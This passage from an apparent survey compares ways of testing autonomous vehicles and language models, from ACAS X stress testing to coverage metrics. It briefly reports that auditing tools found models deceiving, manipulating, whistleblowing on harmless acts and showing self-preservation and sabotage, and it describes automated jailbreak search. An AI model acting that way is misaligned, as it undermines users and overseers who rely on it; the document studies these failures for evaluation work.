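To sample from recorded operations, engineers collect data from ordinary traffic and pick out the moments that match the scenario being tested. They measure the parameters in each moment, fit a probability distribution to the measurements and draw new scenarios from it. Situations then come up in the simulation about as often as they do in traffic, so the share of simulated scenarios that end in failure estimates the share to expect in use.

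Aviation has used this method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a statistical model of aircraft encounters from radar data covering the whole national airspace. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results for nearly six million simulated encounters. Near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, occurred in about 1 in 4,600 encounters with TCAS and 1 in 5,700 with ACAS X.

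Such sampling finds failures slowly because good systems seldom fail. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at present traffic. Recordings of real flights therefore contain almost no collisions.

In domain randomization, engineers choose a range for each simulator setting and draw a new value for every run, so they need no recordings. They usually also vary how the simulated world looks, including the color of a van, the angle of the sun and the texture of the road. Roboticists use the method mainly in training, hoping that a robot that has coped with thousands of odd-looking simulated worlds will also cope with the real one. In testing, it can reveal that a vision system depends on something irrelevant, such as a van being white.

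The failure rate is easy to misread because it depends on the range of distances the tester chooses. Suppose the car in the example takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. At 40 km/h it needs about 14.4 meters to stop. If the tester draws the distance evenly from 5 to 40 meters and the pedestrian stays in the car's path, about 27 percent of runs end in a collision. On a real street, perhaps one pedestrian in a hundred steps out that close to a moving car, so the 27 percent is a poor measure of the danger there.

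### Searching for the boundary

Most of those runs are also uninformative, because the car always stops at 35 meters and never stops at 6. A tester learns more near 14 meters, where a small change in the situation changes the outcome, and can find that region by repeatedly halving the interval. The car hits the pedestrian at 5 meters and stops at 40, so the next run is at 22.5, where it stops, and the next is at 13.75, where it does not. Eight runs in total place the boundary between 14.3 and 14.8 meters, while testing every half meter from 5 to 40 would take 71.

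Halving works for one parameter with a single boundary. With several parameters the boundary is a surface of unknown shape, and there may be more than one. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to find such surfaces for uncrewed underwater vehicles. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe an early version, which works as follows:

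1. The tool runs some scenarios in a simulator and scores them.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It picks the next scenario where the model predicts a steep change in the score, while still favoring areas with few tests.
4. After many rounds, it pairs neighboring scenarios that had different outcomes. The boundary runs between them.

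In their example, a simulated vehicle had to cross a two-kilometer area, reach a goal and get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 meters wide, whose positions gave six parameters. The tool recorded whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it came back. To measure how well the search worked, Mullins and colleagues ran it on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. The search found nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many runs as evenly spread sampling needed. Adding a third dimension sharply increased the number of runs, and they acknowledge that this happens with every search of this kind.

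The early work assumed that the same scenario always ends the same way. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, dropped this assumption. They generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times, with ocean currents and a navigation system that gradually lost track of the vehicle's position. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on one run, missed its survey target on another and strayed into a forbidden area on a third. As they increased the navigation error, the boundary widened until it filled the whole test space and no longer gave the engineers any information.

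The remedy was to search using continuous measures, such as how close the vehicle came to its target, instead of pass or fail. These measures still showed where the vehicle changed its plan, for instance by turning for home early, even when bad navigation made it fail nearly every time. Language-model evaluators have a similar difficulty because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

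The Navy has used the tool at its test facilities. According to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, engineers turned simulated cases into field tests and ran them on a real vehicle at Keyport, Washington. The search selects places where behavior changes, but it does not estimate how often a vehicle will meet an obstacle there.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A simulated pedestrian who sprints out at the last instant will cause a crash with any car, so a search that looks only for crashes returns many that no designer could prevent. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the aim is to choose disturbances *x₀*, *x₁*, …, *x_T* that maximize

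*p*(*x₀* | *s₀*) · *p*(*x₁* | *s₁*) · … · *p*(*x_T* | *s_T*), provided that the run ends in *E*

Here *xₜ* is the random disturbance at step *t*, such as a gust of wind or a change in a pedestrian's pace. *sₜ* is the state of the simulation at that step, *p* is the probability of the disturbance in that state, and *E* is the set of failures. Suppose that in any second a pedestrian has a 20 percent chance of speeding up and a 0.1 percent chance of turning back. All else being equal, a crash that requires the pedestrian to speed up twice has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while a crash that requires the pedestrian to turn back once has a probability of 0.001. The search should therefore return the first crash.

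A reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, picks the disturbances. At every step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. It also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance from failure if it doesn't. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most probable run among those that fail gets the highest total reward. The penalty is smaller for nearer misses, so the program can learn from its runs before it has found any failure.

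Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was developing it. The FAA supplied the software as a sealed program, so the researchers could not inspect its internal state. Their search controlled only the seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random events. Replaying the same list of seeds reproduces a failure exactly.

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Ordinary random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The 18 percent is the search's success rate and does not mean that ACAS X fails in 18 percent of encounters, because each search ran 2,000 simulations from one starting position, and the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble.

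In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, although his or her aircraft was now the lower one. In several three-aircraft cases, the systems coordinated in pairs and sent one another conflicting messages, so all three crews received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this fault and was working on it.

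Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Searching from 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, from 10 of those positions. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed, from 22 positions. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

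The probabilities depend on the model used to calculate them. The simulated pilots always followed instructions after a fixed delay, the sensors had no noise, and the pilots did not get the early warning that real crews receive before an instruction. Lee and colleagues therefore judged some of the failures to be even rarer than their model indicated. The model also produces probability densities, which can be used to rank failures by likelihood but do not give the number of accidents per year.

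### How language-model evaluators choose

The simplest method is to use a benchmark's fixed set of questions. In driving tests, this would be called a list of concrete scenarios. The questions are often sorted by topic, but they are not defined by parameters or ranges. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues point out in *STELLAR* (2026) that the questions may already be in a model's training data and that no fixed list can cover everything people type.

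Testing an agent takes more than a question, so an expert writes a task, such as repairing a program, and sets up the files, the tools and a way to check the result. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) found that most security tests for general-purpose computer agents were made largely by hand, which limits their number. They generated their own tests from a written grid of six kinds of use and 20 kinds of risk.

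Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with a program. One language model may write requests intended to make another misbehave, then revise those that come closest. Other programs alter the wording of a prompt directly. Sorokin and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a random search over the last part of a prompt succeeded in up to 100 percent of attempts on leading models. Like APL's searches, these are adaptive, since earlier results guide later tests.

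Anthropic's Petri extends this to whole conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction in plain language, for example to put the model in charge of a company's email and let it come across evidence of fraud. Another language model, the auditor, plays the user, invents the tools and their output, and adjusts its approach to the tested model's replies. It can also roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, according to a summary of the release titled *Petri*. A third model judges the transcript. Anthropic automated the work because there were more possible behaviors than researchers could test by hand.

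Anthropic released the first version of Petri in October 2025. Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, reports that a trial with 111 scenarios and 14 models revealed deception, manipulation and whistleblowing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January 2026 and measures to counter models' ability to recognize a test. In May, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit evaluator. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that version 3.0 separates the auditor from the model under test, so researchers can adjust each independently. Mitchell also reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

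A seed instruction is a functional scenario, and the auditor turns it into a concrete conversation without first defining a logical scenario. This omission limited one of the early results, in which some models reported harmless acts as wrongdoing because the surrounding story sounded suspicious. A tester could have used a logical scenario, with the seriousness of the act and the tone of the story as parameters, to map the point at which each model starts to report.

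Anthropic's Bloom starts from a behavior instead of a situation. Anthropic describes four stages. A model first works out what the researcher's description of the behavior means, then thinks up scenarios that might bring it out. The tool runs these scenarios with the model under test, and a judge scores each run for the presence of the behavior. The main result is the elicitation rate:

elicitation rate = (runs that score at least 7 out of 10) / (all runs)

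Anthropic published results for 16 models on four behaviors, including self-preservation and sabotage over a long task, with 100 runs for each behavior and three repetitions. A rate of 20 percent would mean that the behavior appeared in 20 of 100 invented situations. Like the 27 percent for the randomized pedestrian, this rate depends on how the situations were chosen, in this case by a language model.

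### STELLAR

Sorokin and colleagues, at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, published STELLAR in January 2026. It resembles vehicle testing more closely than Petri or Bloom does. They used it to look for unsafe answers from stand-alone language models and to test two assistants that find restaurants and other places for drivers, one of them BMW's own.

STELLAR describes each request by three groups of features. Content features include the type of place, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Style features include politeness and slang. Perturbations imitate speech recognition errors, such as a missing word, an "um" or a word replaced by one that sounds the same. The navigation tests have 13 features, which allow 11,664,000 combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take nearly two years.

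The search treats combinations of features somewhat as a breeder treats animals:

1. STELLAR picks 20 combinations at random and removes contradictions, such as a choice of cuisine in a request for a car repair shop.
2. A language model turns each combination into a sentence, such as "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4."
3. The assistant answers, and the tool scores the answer. One score covers its wording and another how well the suggested place fits the request.
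4. The combinations with the worst answers become parents. STELLAR swaps features between them, so that a request for an Italian restaurant and one for a German bar may yield an Italian bar, and changes a few features at random.
5. It repeats the cycle for two or three hours and then lists every request that failed.

In the safety tests, the search uses a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of safe or unsafe. Like the miss distance in adaptive stress testing, the score can guide the search before any failure has been found, because it distinguishes slightly worse answers from slightly better ones.

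On average, STELLAR exposed 2.5 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with, and at best 4.3 times as many. In the safety tests, the share of STELLAR's requests that produced a failure ranged from 27 percent for GPT-5-Chat to 80 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model. A BMW test expert reviewed nine types of failure found in the company's assistant and had not seen two of them in earlier testing. In one, a garbled word made the assistant misread a place name, and in the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a database filter.

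The counts depend on an AI judge that was good but made mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. A search for low scores may also collect cases in which the judge is wrong. On the weaker models, STELLAR found less varied failures than random testing did. On Mistral 7B, it covered 82 percent of the groups of similar failures, while random testing covered 92 percent. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, STELLAR did slightly better than random testing. STELLAR tests only single messages, whereas Petri can test conversations over many turns.

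### Three differences

The table compares the methods on three points that matter to whoever has to act on a failure.

| Method | Is the space of situations written down? | Does a failure come with its likelihood in use? | Can a tester reproduce and vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from recorded operations | Yes, as a fitted distribution | Yes, if the recordings are representative | Yes, exactly, in simulation |
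| Domain randomization | Yes, as ranges | No | Yes, exactly, in simulation |
| Boundary search | Yes, as ranges | No | Yes; the search has already tried close neighbors |
| Adaptive stress testing | Yes, as a model of disturbances | A relative likelihood | Yes, exactly, from the seeds |
| Fixed question sets | Usually only as topics | Usually not | The prompt, yes; the answer may change |
| Expert-written agent tasks | Seldom | Usually not | Yes, if the expert saves the setup; variation takes manual work |
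| Automated red-teaming | Sometimes | Usually not | The prompt, yes; the answer may change |
| Petri and Bloom | In words, as seeds or behaviors | No | From the saved transcript; a new run may differ |
| STELLAR | Yes, as features and values | No | Yes, one feature at a time; the answer may change |

A written description of the possible situations, and the features that distinguish them, lets testers report what their tests left out. They also need it to measure how much the tests covered. Language-model evaluators can write one for a restaurant finder because people ask it for only a few kinds of things. For a general chatbot, they have to choose which features to include. Tests based on politeness and slang but not the user's state of mind would miss a model that encourages delusions.

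Anybody can try to reproduce a language model's failure by saving the prompt and sending it again. A single answer may differ, but ten answers show roughly how often the failure happens, much as APL's ten runs of each scenario did. The developer can also fix the model version and random seed, which an outsider using a hosted model often cannot. Text tests can match real use more closely than simulated driving does, because a user can type exactly the prompt that failed in the test, whereas a simulated pedestrian only resembles a real one.

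Evaluators could have done more to test variations of the failures they find. A transcript from Petri shows that a model lied in one story, but not whether it would still lie if the story had a smaller sum of money or a more polite boss. The Oregon State researchers who tested system-card claims did try variations, by rewording their requests.

### Was search neglected?

Language-model evaluators also use automated search. Red-teaming programs, Petri and STELLAR all use earlier answers to choose later tests. Sorokin and colleagues built STELLAR on OpenSBT, a framework for testing automated driving, and took STELLAR's default settings for breeding test cases from work on vision-based control systems. Language models can also help choose tests for vehicles. Zhao and colleagues describe a Qualcomm study of automatic emergency braking in which language models helped identify 20 percent more hazardous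 scenarios than manual methods.

Parameterized scenarios are rarer in language-model evaluation, but STELLAR uses them, as does ASTRAL, an earlier tool that combines features of unsafe requests in a table. Ma and colleagues' grid is a coarser version for agents. Evaluators of narrow products seem to be adopting parameterized scenarios faster than evaluators of general models, perhaps because they can take the parameters from the product.

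The complaint is strongest when it concerns how likely the test situations are to occur. STELLAR draws on real requests to choose its style features, but its search gives a common phrasing no more weight than one that no driver would use. Petri and Bloom likewise report how a model behaves in situations that somebody thought worth testing. A company that runs a popular chatbot could, within the limits of users' privacy, use its records of what people ask much as Lincoln Laboratory used radar data.

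Weighting test situations by their likelihood was never the general rule in testing autonomous systems. Domain randomization and boundary search don't use such weights, and the Department of Defense lists adversarial testing among its best practices for autonomous systems. The weights also suit some hazards better than others. Pilots do not try to collide, so how often a maneuver appears in radar data is a fair guide to the risk it poses. But someone who wants a chatbot's help with a poison will look for an unusual prompt that works and may post it online, after which it is no longer rare. For deliberate misuse, a tester learns more from how many attempts it took to find the prompt than from how often ordinary users would type it.

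## How can testers measure what they have covered?

A company that has run 5,000 tests on a chatbot can report how many the chatbot passed, but whether 5,000 is a lot depends on the situations the chatbot will meet in use. To judge that, testers need a list of items to cover. Coverage is the share of those items that the tests reached. The items can be lines of code, conditions in the world or the internal units of a neural network, and the same test can cover 100 percent of one list and less than 10 percent of another.

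### Conditions and lines of code

The Department of Defense defines coverage as the set of input conditions and combinations of conditions under which testers understand how a system behaves. For an autonomous vehicle, these conditions include rain, wind, sun angle, the ground surface, bystanders, wildlife, enemy actions and the vehicle's teammates. They easily combine into billions or trillions of situations.

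The department distinguishes this from code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. The simplest version is statement coverage, which counts the instructions that ran at least once. Suppose an airplane must sound a warning if it is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. One test at 300 feet with the gear up would run every instruction but would not reveal that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

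Life-critical aviation software has to meet a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In this example, that takes two more tests, one at 300 feet with the gear down and one at 2,000 feet with the gear up. The faulty program would sound the warning in both, so the engineers would find the mistake.

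Neither measure is much use for a neural network. The program that runs one consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and almost any input passes through all of them. The network's response to a white truck or a rude question depends on numbers it learned in training, not on branches in the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly chosen input was enough for 100 percent code coverage in most of the systems they tested. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) conclude that MC/DC does not fit neural networks, where the input is what matters. NIST suggests that measuring input coverage may be the only way to tell whether the tests of an autonomous system with learned parts were adequate.

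### Why pairs go a long way

Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that hit a trailer after failing to recognize it as an obstacle. The trailer was white and high off the ground, and the sky behind it was bright. Testers who had tried each of these conditions separately could have missed the problem, but they can't test every possible combination of conditions.

Most software failures need only a few conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which all or nearly all failures involved between one and six factors. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that, in crashes of applications such as medical devices and web browsers, two interacting variables were enough to trigger between 70 and 95 percent of the failures, and six were enough for practically all of them. In a two-variable failure, for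 instance, a program might fail only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. NIST (2016) added that no one, including its own researchers, had found a failure that involved more than six.

An earlier summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". A failure that needs eight conditions at once will also rarely occur, so records are less likely to include it.

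Combinatorial coverage builds on this finding. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* gives a definition that testers can apply to any existing set of tests:

*t*-way coverage = (combinations of *t* values that occur in at least one test) / (all valid combinations of *t* values)

With *t* = 2 the formula counts pairs of values, and with *t* = 3 it counts triples. Suppose a team is testing a chatbot and chooses five factors with four values each:

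- the topic: medicine, law, money or weapons
- the language: English, Spanish, Hindi or Swahili
- the user's mood: calm, hurried, angry or despairing
- the form of the request: a plain question, a story, a role-play or a school essay
- its place in the conversation: message 1, 5, 20 or 50

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. There are ten ways to pick two of the factors, and each pick allows 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs. The 16 tests below cover all 160. Each cell is one test and gives the mood, form and message number.

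| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | calm, question, 1 | hurried, role-play, 50 | angry, essay, 5 | despairing, story, 20 |
| **Law** | hurried, story, 5 | calm, essay, 20 | despairing, role-play, 1 | angry, question, 50 |
| **Money** | angry, role-play, 20 | despairing, question, 5 | calm, story, 50 | hurried, essay, 1 |
| **Weapons** | despairing, essay, 50 | angry, story, 1 | hurried, question, 20 | calm, role-play, 5 |

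A reader can check this by choosing any two values, such as "angry" and "story", and finding the one cell that contains both. Each test contains ten pairs, so the 16 tests contain 160, and in this arrangement no pair occurs twice. Testers call such a set a covering array.

If the chatbot always breaks down late in a Hindi conversation, the test about money in Hindi at message 50 will reveal it. But suppose the chatbot handles medical questions badly only when a despairing person asks in English. The table includes each pair of these conditions, but never all three together. Each test contains ten triples, so the 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 possible triples, or 25 percent, and 1.6 percent of the full combinations. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and 64 are enough if they are chosen well.

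Covering a pair once is also weak evidence if the chatbot's answers vary. A model that fails one time in ten in Hindi will probably pass any single test.

Testers of military systems already plan tests this way. NIST describes combinatorial testing as an extension of design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from few tests. Department of Defense regulations require such methods. For autonomous systems, the department advises running large, cheap batches of simulated tests first to choose the conditions for the expensive field tests.

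Researchers have also applied combinatorial coverage to the data that learned systems train on. A presentation at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop describes software that decides whether an aerial image contains an airplane. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. To look for an explanation, the researchers described every image by 12 features with three ranges each and checked which pairs of values occurred in one collection but not the other, since a larger collection can still lack combinations that a smaller one has. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used pictures of handwritten digits to show that combinatorial coverage can help testers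 select test sets that stress a learned model.

### Counting neurons

Other software engineers tried to adapt code coverage itself to neural networks. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017. A neuron in such a network is a small unit that computes a number from its inputs and passes it on, and they treated an active neuron much like a line of code that has run:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

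In most of the systems the researchers tested, a random input that ran all of the code activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. The researchers thought that errors might lie in the parts that ordinary tests leave inactive. For example, a network that separates faces from cars might have one neuron that responds to noses and another to red. Few photographs activate both, so random testing is unlikely to reveal that the network mistakes a clown for a car.

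Their program, DeepXplore, needed several networks trained for the same job. It started from an ordinary image and changed it step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate inactive neurons. Disagreement meant that at least one network was probably wrong, so nobody had to label the image by hand. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but when the same picture was made slightly darker, it turned right, into the guardrail.

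DeepXplore searched for disagreement and coverage at the same time, so its success did not prove that coverage had helped. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that it probably had not. Their preliminary experiments suggested that earlier studies had found faults because they searched for inputs that fool a network. Such inputs appeared nearly everywhere in the space that the coverage criteria divide up, whether or not coverage was high. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

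The measure was also easy to satisfy. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100 percent. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same input produces 67 percent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75.

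Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the largest of these tests. They took two standard methods for altering an image until a network misreads it and added a term that rewards activity in more neurons, so that they could raise coverage deliberately and measure the effects. They generated 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images, for eight networks that read digits, recognized objects or steered a car. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more faults in only 2 of 64 results, and it correlated with finding fewer faults in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

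The "faults" in this study were images altered on purpose to fool the network, so the result may not hold for errors on ordinary images. The researchers warned against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, but did not call it useless. They also cited evidence that code coverage, the measure on which neuron coverage was modeled, may not track the number of defects found in conventional software.

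Sun, Huang and colleagues refined the idea in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, designing four criteria inspired by MC/DC. One checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) was more favorable to the neuron measures and found that they complement measures that ignore the network's structure.

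A later refinement, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object on more basic grounds that a coverage measure should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. NLC measures spread by variance. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the original tests are still included. NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the score by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no known maximum, so testers can't tell when they have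 done enough.

### Coverage inside a language model

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tried the neuron measures on four open language models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether the measures respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They were left with five criteria, because many existing ones require the range of every neuron's output over all the training data, which is impractical for models of this size. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

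Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary requests and measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 more prompts. Paraphrases of the original requests should add little, since they test nothing new, while jailbreaks should add a lot. Neuron coverage in the models' attention layers, which combine information from different words, rose by 3 percent with the paraphrases and by 15 percent with the jailbreaks. Under a criterion that counts distinct patterns among the most active neurons, coverage rose by 33 percent with either set. This criterion measured little more than the number of prompts, because nearly every prompt produced its own pattern.

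Neuron coverage passed this test, which is easier than the one it failed in 2020. Zhou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks activate different neurons from ordinary requests, and a detector they built on that difference classified 93.61 percent of prompts correctly. They did not test whether, among test suites of equal size, those with higher coverage expose more failures. Coverage also rose in two models that had not been trained to refuse anything, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that one reason is the odd wording of many jailbreaks.

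Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, published in February, took a different approach. Most of what happens inside a language model has nothing to do with safety, so they measure only the part that seems to. The method has three steps:

1. The testers pick about 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over the kinds of harm they care about. This is the calibration set.
2. They record the model's internal state for each request, as a long list of numbers, and find the 64 directions in which these states differ most. Some directions have a recognizable meaning. In one model, the requests that scored highest on one direction were about making weapons, and on another about self-harm.
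3. They measure how strongly each prompt in the test suite activates each direction, and count how much of the whole set of directions the suite has reached.

For direction *j*, the activation of a prompt *x* is

*fⱼ*(*x*) = *vⱼ* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ₀*)

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal state, *μ₀* is the average state over the calibration set, and *vⱼ* is the direction.

Six criteria turn these activations into percentages. One is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold. Another applies NIST's pairwise idea inside the model, measuring the share of pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together. With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs. All six are shares of a fixed list, so adding a prompt can't lower them, and they can't exceed 100%.

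The results are clearest for harmless requests, which should not add to coverage. When Wei and colleagues added them to a suite from SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that the Oregon State researchers used, the average of the six new criteria rose by 0.8 percent, while the average of the five neuron criteria rose by 21.6 percent. On OR-Bench, the increases were 2.7 and 43.3 percent. Scores on the new criteria also rose with variety. A suite of 100 prompts from ten categories of harm scored 52 percent higher than one of the same size from two categories, while the neuron average hardly changed.

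Testers could use this to choose prompts from a large pool. In a test on SORRY-Bench, half of the pool consisted of paraphrases and harmless requests. Selecting by one group of the new criteria found about 75 percent of the useful prompts by the halfway point. Selecting by neuron coverage found 25 percent, which is worse than chance.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Successful jailbreaks raised the average by 7.7 percent on SORRY-Bench, compared with 5.8 percent for the same number of other harmful prompts. On OR-Bench, with a 13-billion-parameter model, the increases were nearly the same, at 5.1 and 5.0 percent. Some of the highest-scoring prompts also look harmless. The one that added the most to the count of pairs was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?"

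The score also depends on the calibration set. When none of the categories in a suite had appeared there, the average score was 25 percent lower than when all of them had. Wei and colleagues regard this as proof that the method measures the concepts they chose, but it also means that the score may miss a danger that is missing from the calibration set. They tested only models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method also needs a model's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't give to outsiders, so outside evaluators usually could not use it, though developers could use it on their own models.

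### HELM's grid

The best-known attempt to state coverage for language models is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022 by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford. It defines coverage by the tests alone. Each scenario is described by a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about English encyclopedia articles. The researchers chose 16 core scenarios and seven things to measure, including accuracy, robustness to small changes in wording, bias and toxicity. They could measure 98 of the 112 possible combinations, or 87.5 percent.

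The project also measured how patchy earlier testing had been. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on 17.9 percent of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenarios in common. Liang and colleagues tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised the average to 96 percent.

The 96 percent refers to the 16 scenarios listed in Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, not to everything people do with language models. The paper never claimed to cover all of those uses, and it named gaps such as questions in neglected dialects of English. The percentage showed that buyers and researchers could now compare the models, which was a real gain. It is a good measure of how well the tests matched the models' uses only if the scenarios were well chosen.

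The grid did not last as a general standard. HELM Lite, which the Stanford group released in 2023, had ten scenarios and concentrated on accuracy. HELM Capabilities, from 2025, used one benchmark for each of five abilities, and safety had moved to a separate ranking. The broader ambition lasted better in narrow fields. For MedHELM, also from 2025, researchers worked with 29 clinicians, who could say with authority what their work involves, to list 121 medical tasks in 22 groups. They then found or built benchmarks for every group.

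### Who chooses the list?

Critics of coverage figures for chatbots can therefore argue that natural language has no agreed list of factors, so any percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of what to include. Suppose a colleague adds the user's age to the chatbot example as a sixth factor with four values, and all 16 tests involved adults. The tests now cover 180 of 240 pairs, so coverage has dropped from 100 to 75 percent, although the tests are the same. A developer who wanted a high figure could leave age off the list.

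Testers of vehicles have this problem too. The Department of Defense warns that coverage becomes harder to achieve when testers define the input variables too broadly or too narrowly, or fail to identify all the relevant conditions early. But vehicle testers can rely more on physics when choosing variables. Engineers can measure how fog affects a camera, so they have grounds for including visibility and for deciding how finely to divide it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a user's politeness affects a language model.

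NIST's finding that failures usually involve small numbers of factors may not apply to language models either, because it comes from conventional software. Some jailbreaks add a long string of apparently meaningless characters to a request. The string might work only if dozens of characters are in the right places, and no list of topics and moods would include it.

A partial list is still useful if the testers publish it. Readers who see the five factors can point out that age is missing, which they couldn't do if they saw only "5,000 tests, 98 percent passed." The Oregon State researchers could name the system-card claims that no prompt tested because they had listed the claims first. The percentage is of little use by itself, so a coverage report should give the factors, their values and the combinations that nobody tested. The testers should also settle the list before they see the results.

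The case for a published list seems stronger than the objection for ordinary use, but it is weaker for deliberate attacks. An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Several teams could independently write lists of factors for the same chatbot, and each could use its list to score the same test suites. If the resulting rankings differed greatly, the critics would be right that the percentages are arbitrary.

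The researchers would then wait for failures in real use and count how many of the listed factors each one needed, as NIST did for conventional software. If most failures needed only one or two, and suites with high coverage had caught more of them than random suites of the same size, the declared lists would have proved useful. If most failures depended on something that was on nobody's list, a high coverage percentage would give testers false confidence. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues ran this experiment, but a company could start on it with existing records of its chatbot's failures.

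## How much testing is enough to support a claim of reliability?

A chatbot that has passed 300 tests in a row may still fail once in every hundred uses, even if the tests covered every listed condition. The number of tests needed to support a claim of reliability depends mainly on the claimed failure rate. The calculation is simple if no test fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The chance that the system passes all *n* trials is

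(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to take the value at which a clean record would come up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

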